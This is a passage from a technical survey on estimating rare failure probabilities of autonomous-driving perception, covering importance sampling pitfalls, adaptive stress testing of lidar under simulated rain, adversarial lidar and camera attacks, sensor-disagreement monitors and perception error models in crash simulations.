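If the predictor gives such scenes a score close to zero, testers will hardly ever run them. Suppose that in the two-scene example it puts the failure probability of rare scenes at 1 in 100 million, when the true value is 1 in 10, and is right about common scenes. Only one test in 10,000 then uses a rare scene. In 87% of test campaigns with 14,000 runs, no rare scene produces a failure, and the estimate averages about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. In most of the other campaigns, a single rare-scene failure with a weight of 99 raises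 the estimate to about 0.007, more than six times the true rate. The method is unbiased, since the average over all campaigns is correct, but almost every individual campaign gives a badly wrong estimate.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this. Each failure has a ratio, which is its probability among all failures under the assumed distribution divided by the probability that the proposal draws it. The number of runs must be much larger than this ratio for nearly all failures that would occur under the assumed distribution. In the example, the ratio is 910 with random testing. With the mistaken predictor, it is about 90,000 for a failure in a rare scene, so targeted testing needs about a hundred times as many runs as random testing to become reliable.

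Testers who don't know where the failures are can't calculate this ratio. They usually check how much the weighted results vary instead, but Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this check is unsound. Whatever tolerance testers choose, the estimated variance will probably fall below it after a certain number of runs, however far the estimate still is from the truth. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose measuring how much of the total weight comes from the single largest weight. This worked better in their examples, but it fails in one case they describe, where half of the true probability lies on one outcome out of a great many and the proposal rarely draws that outcome.

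The problem is particularly serious if a system fails in two unrelated ways. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case in which a single random quantity follows a bell curve and the system fails at both extremes. Suppose the system fails when the quantity is more than 4 standard deviations above the average or more than 3 below. A tester who knows only about the upper region and centres the proposal distribution there will almost never draw a value from the lower one. The estimated failure rate settles at 0.00003, while the true rate is 0.0014, about 44 times higher.

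Arief and colleagues also found this effect in an experiment with two failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of them. Its estimate was about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A version with two bell curves instead of one performed well. O'Kelly and colleagues' motorway tests also rely on the cross-entropy method, although a more flexible family of proposals can cover several regions.

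### Limiting the damage

Uesato and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the danger of blind spots: choosing a diverse set of scenes instead of close variants of the highest-scoring one, and replacing the square root with an adjustable exponent. A smaller exponent brings the proposal closer to the assumed scene distribution, and an exponent of 0 is random testing. In the example, lowering the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the share of rare scenes under the mistaken predictor from 0.01% to 0.1%, but reduces the gain when the predictor is right from 6.5-fold to 3.8-fold. A scene with a score of zero remains untested at any exponent above 0.

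Mixing in some random tests works better. If a share c of the runs follows the predictor and the rest are random, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − c). The table gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 10% in the two-scene example.

| How the scenes are chosen | Correct predictor | Predictor that misses the rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All by the predictor | 14,000 | 8,200,000 |
| Half by the predictor, half at random | 16,000 | 172,000 |
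| All at random | 91,000 | 91,000 |

Making half the tests random adds about 2,000 runs if the predictor is right. If the predictor is wrong, the mixture needs about twice as many runs as random testing, instead of 90 times as many.

Because the weights have a known maximum, testers can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that with probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no higher than

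μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − c)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results. The limit holds for any number of runs above one and even if the predictor is wrong, because a poor predictor increases V and so raises the limit.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to brake behind another and fails in 0.845% of runs. Ten times as many runs brought the method's limit on the failure rate about ten times closer to the true rate, compared with about three times closer for the standard limit from random testing. The gain was small for a simulated drone, because the region that the researchers had marked as dangerous missed some of the failures. After a million runs, the limit for the drone was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing and a true rate of about 1.37%.

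The formula is less useful when failures are very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes more than 8 million runs because of the last term alone, even if none of them fails. Random testing can support the same claim with about 3 million runs without a failure.

Getting below that requires an assumption about where failures lie. Arief and colleagues assume that if a scene causes a failure, every more extreme scene does too. One safe run then shows that all milder scenes are safe, and the method treats every other scene as a possible failure unless another safe run rules it out. This can overestimate the failure rate but cannot miss a failure region. They applied the method to a simulated car following a human driver whose acceleration changes at random every four seconds. Checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about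 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, while they estimated that random testing would take 3.7 months.

The assumption makes sense for braking, since harder braking by the car ahead is more dangerous, but it is doubtful for perception. In the experiment by Dreossi and colleagues, AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, so "more extreme" has no clear meaning for a car's sideways position. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases. The method also assumes that the random quantities follow bell curves. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) later applied learned importance sampling to a camera task, testing a traffic-sign classifier. This took 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a relative error of 10%.

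Some methods need even fewer runs of the driving system because they replace it with a statistical model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes fitting such a model to a small number of real test results and then applying importance sampling to it. The importance weights correct for how the scenes were drawn, but not for differences between the model and the real system. In Uesato and colleagues' method, the predictor only chooses the tests, and every recorded outcome comes from the real system.

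### When the assumed scenes are wrong

All these estimates and limits refer to the assumed scene distribution p. If scenes really occur with probabilities p*(x), the failure rate on the road is Σ p*(x) f(x), and the test is wrong by

Σ (p*(x) − p(x)) f(x).

Neither the number of runs nor the proposal appears in this expression, so more testing and a better predictor can't reduce the error.

Suppose rare scenes in the example make up 3% of driving instead of the assumed 1%. The true failure rate is then 0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.0031. A campaign with 14,000 runs and the best proposal will still typically give an estimate of about 0.0011, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0009 to 0.0013. With a hundred times as many runs, the interval narrows to between 0.00108 and 0.00112, but the true rate is nearly three times the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only for the distribution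 the testers assumed, and nothing in the test results shows that this distribution is wrong.

The same applies to the noise model. If it makes glare too rare or too brief, f(x) is too low in every scene where glare matters, and correcting the scene frequencies won't help.

Researchers acknowledge this dependence. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the probability they calculate is meaningful only to the extent that they can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour. They learned their distribution from recordings of motorway traffic. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a general-audience account of Dietrich and colleagues' method, lists both the operating distribution and the simulator among the assumptions behind the guarantee. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) observes that many studies avoid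 the problem by estimating the failure rate within a single type of scenario. Converting such a figure into a failure rate for driving as a whole still requires finding out how often that scenario occurs.

Liu and colleagues simulate drivers who sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers adjust how often each kind of human error occurs until the mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics. This makes the other drivers more realistic, but it doesn't calibrate sensor noise. The framework is meant to test the decisions of a car whose own systems work without errors.

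If testers later learn how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, they may not need new runs. The two-scene results give a separate failure probability for each kind of scene, so the overall failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.0999r, where r is the share of rare scenes. This works only if the tests included every relevant kind of scene and the failure probability within each kind is the same on the road as in the tests. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) develops confidence limits for systems whose test mix differs from the mix in use.

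Testers can also include the uncertainty about the frequencies in the result. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language models, and its method applies directly to driving scenes. The method replaces each frequency with a range. If m of M recorded scenes are of a certain kind, the estimated share runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With one rare scene among 100 recorded ones and s = 2, a common choice, the share lies between 1.0% and 2.9%. The failure rate in the example then lies between 0.0011 and 0.0030. The interval from the test runs alone is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty about the frequencies.

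More recordings narrow this range if they come from the roads where the car will drive. Estimating a 1% share with a standard error of a tenth of that share takes about 10,000 independent scenes. For a kind of scene that accounts for one scene in a million, the same relative precision takes about 100 million.

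## Experiments on recorded camera and lidar data

A recording fixes the road, the traffic and the car's own movements, so testers can change only the sensor data. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used recorded lidar scans to search for the most likely way rain could make a perception system lose track of a vehicle or mispredict its path.

### Adaptive stress testing

Delecki and colleagues use adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. It was developed for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to cars in a simulated pedestrian crossing, and others have since applied it to a commercial truck. In the crossing study, they searched for disturbances that would make the car hit a pedestrian. Delecki and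 colleagues search only for disturbances that make the perception system misread the scene, so a recording is enough.

The search is a Markov decision process in which the tester's algorithm chooses an action at each time step. The action is a seed, a number that initializes a random number generator. The noise model uses the seed to draw a disturbance, such as a particular pattern of raindrops, and the perception system processes the altered scan. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the list of seeds used so far determines the state of the run. The algorithm can replay any run from its list of seeds and needs no access to the perception system's internals.

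The reward for choosing seed a is

- 0 if perception has failed,
- log p(a) if the run continues,
- −α if the recording ends without a failure,

where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance under the noise model and α is a large penalty. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one. This assumes that disturbances are independent from one scan to the next. That is reasonable for individual raindrops, which fall out of a laser beam almost at once, but not for dirt on the lidar's window.

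Delecki and colleagues maximise the reward with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are sequences of seeds. The algorithm plays each new branch to the end of the run, records the total reward and returns more often to branches that scored well. There are too many seeds to try them all, so it adds new ones at a branching point only as it visits that point more often. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. The network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

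Koren and colleagues also penalized runs without a collision more heavily the further the pedestrian ended up from the car, which steers the search towards near misses. Delecki and colleagues' reward has no such term, so their search has little guidance until it finds its first failure in a scene.

### Fifteen missing points

In their simplest experiment, Delecki and colleagues disturbed the data for a single vehicle, which was turning left and gradually disappearing from view. The noise model deletes each lidar point on the vehicle with probability 0.1. If the vehicle has m points in a scan and n of them disappear, the probability of that disturbance is

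p(a) = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n).

Perception fails if the tracker loses the vehicle or places it more than 2 metres from its true position, or if the most likely predicted path ends more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Delecki and colleagues chose these thresholds, but think manufacturers and policymakers should set them in practice.

The search found a failure that required deleting only 15 points, all from the front of the vehicle in the third scan. The detector then got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the predictor output a path in the opposite direction. The researchers compared this with an existing attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most. That attack deleted 112 points, some in every scan, and the detector never detected the vehicle. Each deletion makes a sequence nine times less probable, so over the same scans, the attack's sequence would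 be about 10^92 times less likely than the one with 15 deletions.

Under this noise model, it is unusual for all 15 deletions to occur in one scan while the other scans stay intact. The number itself is not unusual, since the vehicle had at least 112 points over the attacked run and the model would delete 11 or more on average. The reward also favours early failures, because even a scan with no deletions lowers the total. If the vehicle has 100 points, such a scan lowers it by 10.5, about as much as five deletions.

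### Simulated rain in 123 scenes

The larger experiment used 123 scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. A physics-based model of rain deleted lidar points, added errors to the measured distances and created false points where raindrops reflect the laser. Delecki and colleagues tested heavy rain (20 to 40 millimetres per hour) and lighter rain (5 to 15). They excluded errors that also occurred without rain, and counted a prediction as a failure only if the predictor's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres off. Their search and a random search each had up to 2,000 iterations per scene.

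| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points deleted from the affected vehicle | Observations of the vehicle up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 7.5 |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 12.2 |
| Tree search, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 8.6 |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 13.9 |
| Attack that deletes critical points | 69.1% | 8.1% | 5.8 |

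In heavy rain, the tree search found failures in twice as many scenes as random search. In lighter rain the gap was only about 12 scenes, so chance may account for part of it. The attack succeeded most often, but it deleted about 200 times as large a share of the affected vehicle's points as the tree search did in heavy rain. The tree search deleted only 0.041%, so a vehicle with 100 points would usually lose none. Since the rain moved or removed about 4% of the points in the whole scan, most of the rain failures probably came from shifted or false points.

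All the failures in the table are tracking failures, because a prediction needs a track to start from and the tracker usually failed first. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures, in lighter rain, the tree search found them in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%. The attack found none because it makes vehicles vanish, which leaves no track to predict from. In one prediction failure, the recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left starts to drive straight ahead. The rain makes that vehicle appear to turn right, into the waiting car's lane.

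The tree search took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, compared with 60 for random search and 200 for the attack. One pass of the tree search through all 123 scenes takes almost eight days.

The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which a search could find at least one failure in heavy rain, not the failure rate. Random search gives a better idea of the rate, and it found no failure in heavy rain in three quarters of the scenes. If each of its 2,000 iterations was a complete run, the probability of failure in such a scene is probably below 0.15%. This estimate holds only for this rain model, which the study did not compare with real rain.

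Delecki and colleagues' method also chooses only the disturbances over time, not the scene. It put the same effort into every recording, including those in which no perception error could have mattered, and it counted a lost track on any vehicle as a failure. Kaul and colleagues found that most detection errors are harmless, which suggests that many of these failures would be too. A tester could first rank the scenes with a risk estimate such as w, or with a failure predictor, and run the 90-minute search only on the highest-ranked ones.

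The software under test is also old, with a detector, PointPillars, from 2019 and a tracker and predictor from 2020. Newer detectors can make the later stages more stable. *ADPerf* (2025) measured how far predicted paths shift when slow detection leaves gaps in the data, and the shifts were much smaller with the newer detector CenterPoint than with PointPillars.

### Newer lidar detectors under attack

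In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested PointPillars and three later detectors with five attacks on nuScenes and Waymo data. Four of the attacks use knowledge of the network's internals. The table shows how much of its accuracy on cars each detector lost on nuScenes under three of these attacks. The clean score is mean average precision over all object types, out of 100.

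| Detector | Clean score | Loss when points are shifted | Loss when points are added | Loss when points are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |

The best detector scores almost twice as high as PointPillars on clean data, but is not more robust overall. A detector's weaknesses depend on how it divides up space. PointPillars and PillarNeSt sort the points into vertical columns, which makes them more sensitive to added points. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small three-dimensional cells and are more sensitive to shifted points. On the Waymo data, shifting points reduced accuracy on cars by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, compared with 9.4% for PointPillars.

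Rain removes, shifts and adds lidar points at the same time, so the failure rates that Delecki and colleagues found for PointPillars could be too high or too low for a newer detector, and testers would have to repeat the search on it. Chandorkar and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, since they trained PointPillars themselves and acknowledge that their training settings may not have been the best.

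Two of their other results help in deciding what to test. Among the objects that the detectors still found, the attacks distorted heading more than size or position. A heading error also caused the failure with 15 missing points. When an attack shifted points, detectors lost objects within 20 metres about as easily as distant ones. Testers who assume nearby objects are safe because they have many lidar points would miss these failures.

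The fifth attack works without knowledge of the network and typically reduced accuracy by less than 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to attacks of this kind, but one weak attack is little evidence for that. Delecki and colleagues' search also needs no knowledge of the network, but it used a whole sequence of scans and counted tracking errors, whereas Chandorkar and colleagues measured detection.

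### An object altered for both sensors

Camera and lidar together should be harder to deceive than either alone. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tested this with a traffic cone designed to escape detection by both sensors as the car approaches. They inserted the cone digitally into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 metres ahead of the car, and did not build a physical version.

The researchers tried 450 placements in 150 scenes. They kept the 181 placements, in 86 scenes, where all three detectors recognised an ordinary cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. An attack succeeded if the altered cone scored below 0.3. Two of the detectors, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion, combine camera and lidar data. The third, BEVFormer, uses only camera images but also uses earlier ones.

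DeepInteraction missed the altered cone in all 181 placements, BEVFusion in 148 of 180 and BEVFormer in 155 of 181. To find out which sensor's data caused the misses, Cui and colleagues used data showing the altered cone for one sensor and an ordinary cone for the other. With only the camera images altered, DeepInteraction still missed the cone every time. BEVFusion missed it in 44 placements with only the images altered and in 116 with only the lidar data altered. A second sensor therefore helps only if the detector gives its data enough weight, and DeepInteraction and BEVFusion weight the two sensors very differently.

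BEVFormer's use of earlier images gave it some protection. When those images showed the ordinary cone and only the current one showed the altered version, the attack succeeded in 129 placements instead of 155. Test results also depend on how earlier data is handled. BEVFusion combines the current lidar scan with nine earlier ones. For the same cone, the success rate was 59% when the researchers copied the cone's current points into the earlier scans, and 82% when they recalculated the points for the car's position at each earlier moment. A tester who alters only the latest scan, or copies one disturbance into all of them, can get a misleading result.

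Random changes to the cone's appearance that were visually as large as the attack's did not lower the average score of any of the three detectors. The attack works because its pattern is optimised, and such a pattern would almost never arise by chance. Its success rates show that the detectors have a weakness, but not how often they would miss a cone on the road. Delecki and colleagues' rain disturbances are more informative about that frequency because each one has a probability.

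### Where camera and lidar disagree

All these experiments need recordings in which people have labelled the true objects, but most recorded driving has no labels. Software can still check whether two sensors detect different objects, in which case at least one of them must be wrong. Such disagreements might be an easy way to choose scenes for closer testing.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) implements such a check in 11 lines of code, excluding shared helper functions. The check projects the lidar boxes into the camera image and reports any that do not match a camera box. The researchers inspected 50 of the cases it reported on nuScenes and found a real error in 98% of them. But their camera detector was poor, with a clean score of 10.6, so almost any sample of its output would have contained errors. The 98% figure also does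 not measure how many errors the check missed.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a modern camera detector and a modern lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of the 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, covers the objects that at least one detector missed and gives the share that the other detector found. These are the misses that a check for disagreement between the detectors can notice.

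| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Misses visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 28% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 50% |

Neither detector found 31.2% of the objects. If their misses were independent, the figure would be about 21%, so an object that is hard for one sensor tends to be hard for the other. Of the object types listed, bicycles were missed by both detectors most often, at 46.0%, compared with 23.0% for cars. Small objects were more often visible to the camera alone (16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks).

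The high miss rates are partly due to a strict definition of detection. A detection counts only if its box, seen from above, overlaps the true one by at least 30% of their combined area. For a pedestrian with a box 70 centimetres wide, a detection misplaced by about 40 centimetres counts as a miss. The percentages also depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found was 6.4% instead of 13.7%. However, in all three datasets that Cao and colleagues examined, a larger share of pedestrians than of cars was visible only to the camera. They could not analyse the effects of weather or lighting because the datasets do not record these conditions for individual objects.

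### Disagreement as a risk signal

Disagreement between the camera and lidar is most useful at close range, where it reveals about four in five missed objects, but these are also the errors that a system with both sensors is most likely to correct. If the system accepts any object that either sensor reports, it misses only the objects that neither reports. Disagreement cannot reveal those misses because the sensors agree. An object altered to deceive both sensors would go unnoticed for the same reason.

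Disagreement alone also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests comparing each sensor's data with a prediction based on the previous moments. If only the camera's data differ from the prediction, the camera is probably at fault.

Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show whether an error matters. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a check that instead compares the driving plans produced from each of two sensors' data, and so ignores differences that would not affect the car's path. Antonante and colleagues' alarm goes further and estimates whether the disputed object could cause a collision. Both need more computation than matching boxes, but far less than a 90-minute search.

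Monitoring the detector's internal activity is an alternative that needs only one sensor. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to recognise when CenterPoint had missed an object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. When the network caught 95% of the scans with a miss, it also raised a false alarm on 76% of the scans without one. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because scans with many objects contain both more misses and more confident detections.

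Yatbaz and colleagues report that when the monitor is set to catch half the scans with a miss, it also flags 23.9% of the scans without one. That many false alarms would make the monitor useless in a moving car, but a tester can tolerate them. Misses occurred in 15% of all test scans, so about 27% of the flagged scans would contain one. Testing the flagged scans first would therefore find misses nearly twice as fast as picking scans at random.

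Disagreement between camera and lidar could also serve as a first filter for unlabelled recordings. Some scenes would still need to be chosen at random, because filtering by disagreement would miss any object that neither sensor detects. None of these studies used disagreement to choose scenes for a search like Delecki and colleagues', so how much time it would save is unknown.

### Whether the car would have crashed

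Tests on recordings are open-loop, so they cannot show whether a perception error would have caused a crash. A car that braked late would get closer to the car ahead and might receive enough extra lidar points for the detector to find that car again in time. The recording contains no data from that closer position.

Better scoring on recorded data can partly predict how planners perform in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of eight planners on recorded data with their scores in a closed-loop simulator. The overall scores ranked the planners similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the open-loop score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on that part, so it barely distinguishes them, and the closed-loop score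 also penalises slow driving. Both correlations are uncertain because they come from so few planners, and they compare whole planners rather than the effects of particular perception errors.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), altered lidar data led to collisions even when the detector's accuracy had barely dropped. Conversely, a perception error can be harmless, as when a tracker loses a vehicle that is driving away. Delecki and colleagues point out that the false prediction in their traffic light scene might make the car brake for no reason. But the car was standing still, and whether it would have braked after setting off, with another car close behind, depends on a planner that the experiment did not include.

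## Simulation studies that estimate crash probability

A simulator can show whether a missed detection ends in a crash, but a detector may miss different cars in rendered images than on the road. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore use a perception error model instead of rendered images in their braking test. The model imitates the detector's mistakes and determines at each time step whether the system detects the car ahead.

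### Training a perception error model

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines the output of a perception error model as W + ε, where W is the true scene and ε is the error. The simulator already has W, so the model only needs to supply ε.

Innes and Ramamoorthy first trained YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on KITTI, a public collection of labelled traffic images. They compared the detector's boxes with the labels and recorded a hit or a miss for each of 37,498 obstacles. They described each obstacle by 14 numbers, such as its position and how much of it was hidden. They then trained a small neural network to predict the probability p of a hit from these numbers. Training minimised the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a hit and −log(1 − p) for a miss. Its average is lowest when p equals the actual hit rate for obstacles with the same 14 numbers.

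The simulator can supply the same 14 numbers for any simulated car, so the model can sample a hit or a miss without an image. Rendering and processing images would require roughly ten times as much computation per run. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that photorealism may be unnecessary because the braking system reacts only to hits and misses. It should behave as it would on the road if simulated misses occur in the same situations as real ones and equally often. This works only if the 14 numbers cover everything that makes the detector fail.

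The same approach works for other sensors. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) built error models from nuScenes recordings and used them to test camera, lidar and combined set-ups in a simulator. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes models that replaced lidar detectors and needed less computation, with similar missed detections and driving. Testers who use rendered images instead can check how well they stand in for real ones. *C-DFF* (2026) tested whether a perception model relies on the same parts of the scene in KITTI images and their synthetic copies, and found some differences.

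### Steering the runs towards a crash

A crash in the braking test requires a series of missed detections at the wrong moment, which almost never happens by chance. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore use importance sampling with a proposal distribution that depends on the current state of the run. A small network takes the gap between the cars and outputs a detection probability. It can leave that probability almost unchanged while the gap is safe and lower it when a missed detection would delay braking.

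To train this network, the method has to measure how close each run came to a crash. The researchers wrote the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. The rule is that the gap d must always be at least 2 metres, and the logic turns it into a score,

r = min over t of (d_t − 2).

A run in which the gap shrinks to 3 metres scores 1, and a negative score is a crash.

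At first no run crashes, so the method starts with a looser threshold and tightens it in stages, as in the cross-entropy method. In each of the ten stages, it performs 100 runs, sorts them by score, sets the threshold so that only the worst few meet it, and adjusts the network to make similar runs more likely.

In each adjustment, a run counts according to its importance weight. Over 100 time steps, the weights can differ so much that a single run determines the whole adjustment. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raise each weight to the power 0.1, which reduces a ratio of 10^20 between weights to 100. This makes the training distinguish less sharply between likely and unlikely crashes. They smooth the weights only in training, and the final estimate uses another 100 runs with their full weights.

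### Results of the braking test

The following car makes an emergency stop when it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. For comparison, the researchers tried random testing and a simple proposal under which the following car fails to detect the car ahead half the time, whatever the gap.

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | none |
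| Flat 50% miss rate | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10^-48 | 0.5 × 10^-48 |
| Flat 50% miss rate, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10^-44 | 2.2 × 10^-44 |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10^-15 | 3.8 × 10^-15 |

Random testing shows only that the crash probability is probably below 3 in 10,000. The adaptive method produced an estimate of about 5 in 10^15 and needed about 1,200 runs, including training runs. The flat miss rate caused more crashes, but its estimate from 100 runs is 33 orders of magnitude lower.

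### A small standard error on a wrong estimate

The flat rate produces crashes that would hardly ever happen. Under it, the perception system misses the car ahead in about 50 of 100 time steps, including many when the gap is still safe. According to the error model, a typical crash found this way has a probability of about 10^-87, compared with 10^-18 for a typical crash found by the adaptive method.

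As a simplified example, suppose the error model gives a 1% chance of a miss at each time step, and consider 90 steps in which a miss makes no difference to the outcome. With the flat 50% rate, each hit multiplies the run's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each miss multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Averaged over all possible runs, the product of these 90 factors is exactly 1, so the irrelevant steps should not affect the estimate. But a typical run has 45 hits and 45 misses, and its product is about 10^-63. Nearly all of the average comes from runs with three misses or fewer, which the flat rate produces about once in 10^22 attempts. A test of 1,000 runs will not include one, so its estimate will be far too low.

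The standard error does not account for kinds of runs that never occurred in the simulation. With ten times as many runs, the flat-rate estimate rose by a factor of 18,000, an increase of about 100,000 times the original standard error. The adaptive estimate looks less reliable by this measure, because its standard error is 76% of its value.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs about e^D runs, where D is the average logarithm of the weight when the runs come from the assumed distribution. In the simplified calculation, D is about 57, so the flat rate would need about 10^25 runs. In a similar example, they use flips of a fair coin to estimate results for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With 100 flips per sample, the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout, which made the estimate look more accurate than it was.

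### Testing the adaptive method against a known answer

Some evidence supports the adaptive estimate. The flat-rate estimate moved towards it as the number of runs grew, and two other ways of scoring the runs gave 2.0 and 6.8 in 10^15. But all three scores use the same kind of proposal, so they could all miss the same crashes. Nobody can check the figure by random testing, since it would take about 200 trillion runs on average to produce one crash.

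Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, later tested their adaptive method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car changes lanes on a motorway to avoid an obstacle while other cars merge around it. The error model imitates a PointPillars lidar detector, including its errors in position and heading. The researchers estimated how often the car breaks each of four traffic rules and compared these estimates with the results of 100,000 random runs.

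| Rule | 100,000 random runs | Adaptive importance sampling | Flat 50% miss rate | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 7.1 × 10^-6 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0.0088 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 7.6 × 10^-22 | 2.8 × 10^-8 | 0.0015 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 4.4 × 10^-18 | 2.0 × 10^-8 | 0.0047 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

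The adaptive method's estimates were too low by up to 18 orders of magnitude, and for two rules they were worse than those from the flat miss rate. For the rule about holding up traffic, the method found more violations as training went on, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suspect that the method settled on a small set of unlikely failures. The lane change is harder to learn than the braking test because the proposal has seven inputs instead of one and also has to choose position errors. Even so, the estimate of 5 in 10^15 could be far too low without any visible sign of the error.

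Multilevel splitting, the method in the last column, needs no proposal or weights. It starts with 250 ordinary runs and discards the 25 with the safest scores. To replace each one, it copies a remaining run up to the point where its score first passes the current threshold, then simulates the rest again with new random errors. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimate is 0.9 raised to the number of stages, times the share of final runs that break the rule. Estimating a probability of 0.002 takes about 59 stages.

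Splitting's estimates were within about 30% of the reference values for the first three rules. Its estimate for the fourth was seven times too high, but that reference value rests on only about five violations. The method also failed when the number of discarded runs was badly chosen, because all the remaining runs had identical scores. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, too, can miss a failure mode and underestimate the probability with no sign of the error.

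Importance sampling with a state-dependent proposal can work. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a newer version, which trains its proposal on a changing set of runs and accepts or rejects new runs according to their weights. In one test, a car misjudged the position and speed of a pedestrian at a crossing. With 50,000 runs, the method's estimate of the failure probability was off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for random testing and 22% for a cross-entropy method. The true probability, about 6 in 100,000, was high enough to measure with ten million random runs, but no comparable check exists for a probability of 5 in 10^15.

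### How accurate the error model has to be

Even a perfect sampling method would find only the crash probability that the error model implies. The model of the YOLO detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.777, which means that for a randomly chosen pair of one detected and one missed obstacle, it gives the detected one the higher hit probability 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 14 numbers therefore help to predict misses but leave much unexplained. The model's cross-entropy was 0.226, only 13% lower than the 0.260 of a model that always predicts the average hit rate.

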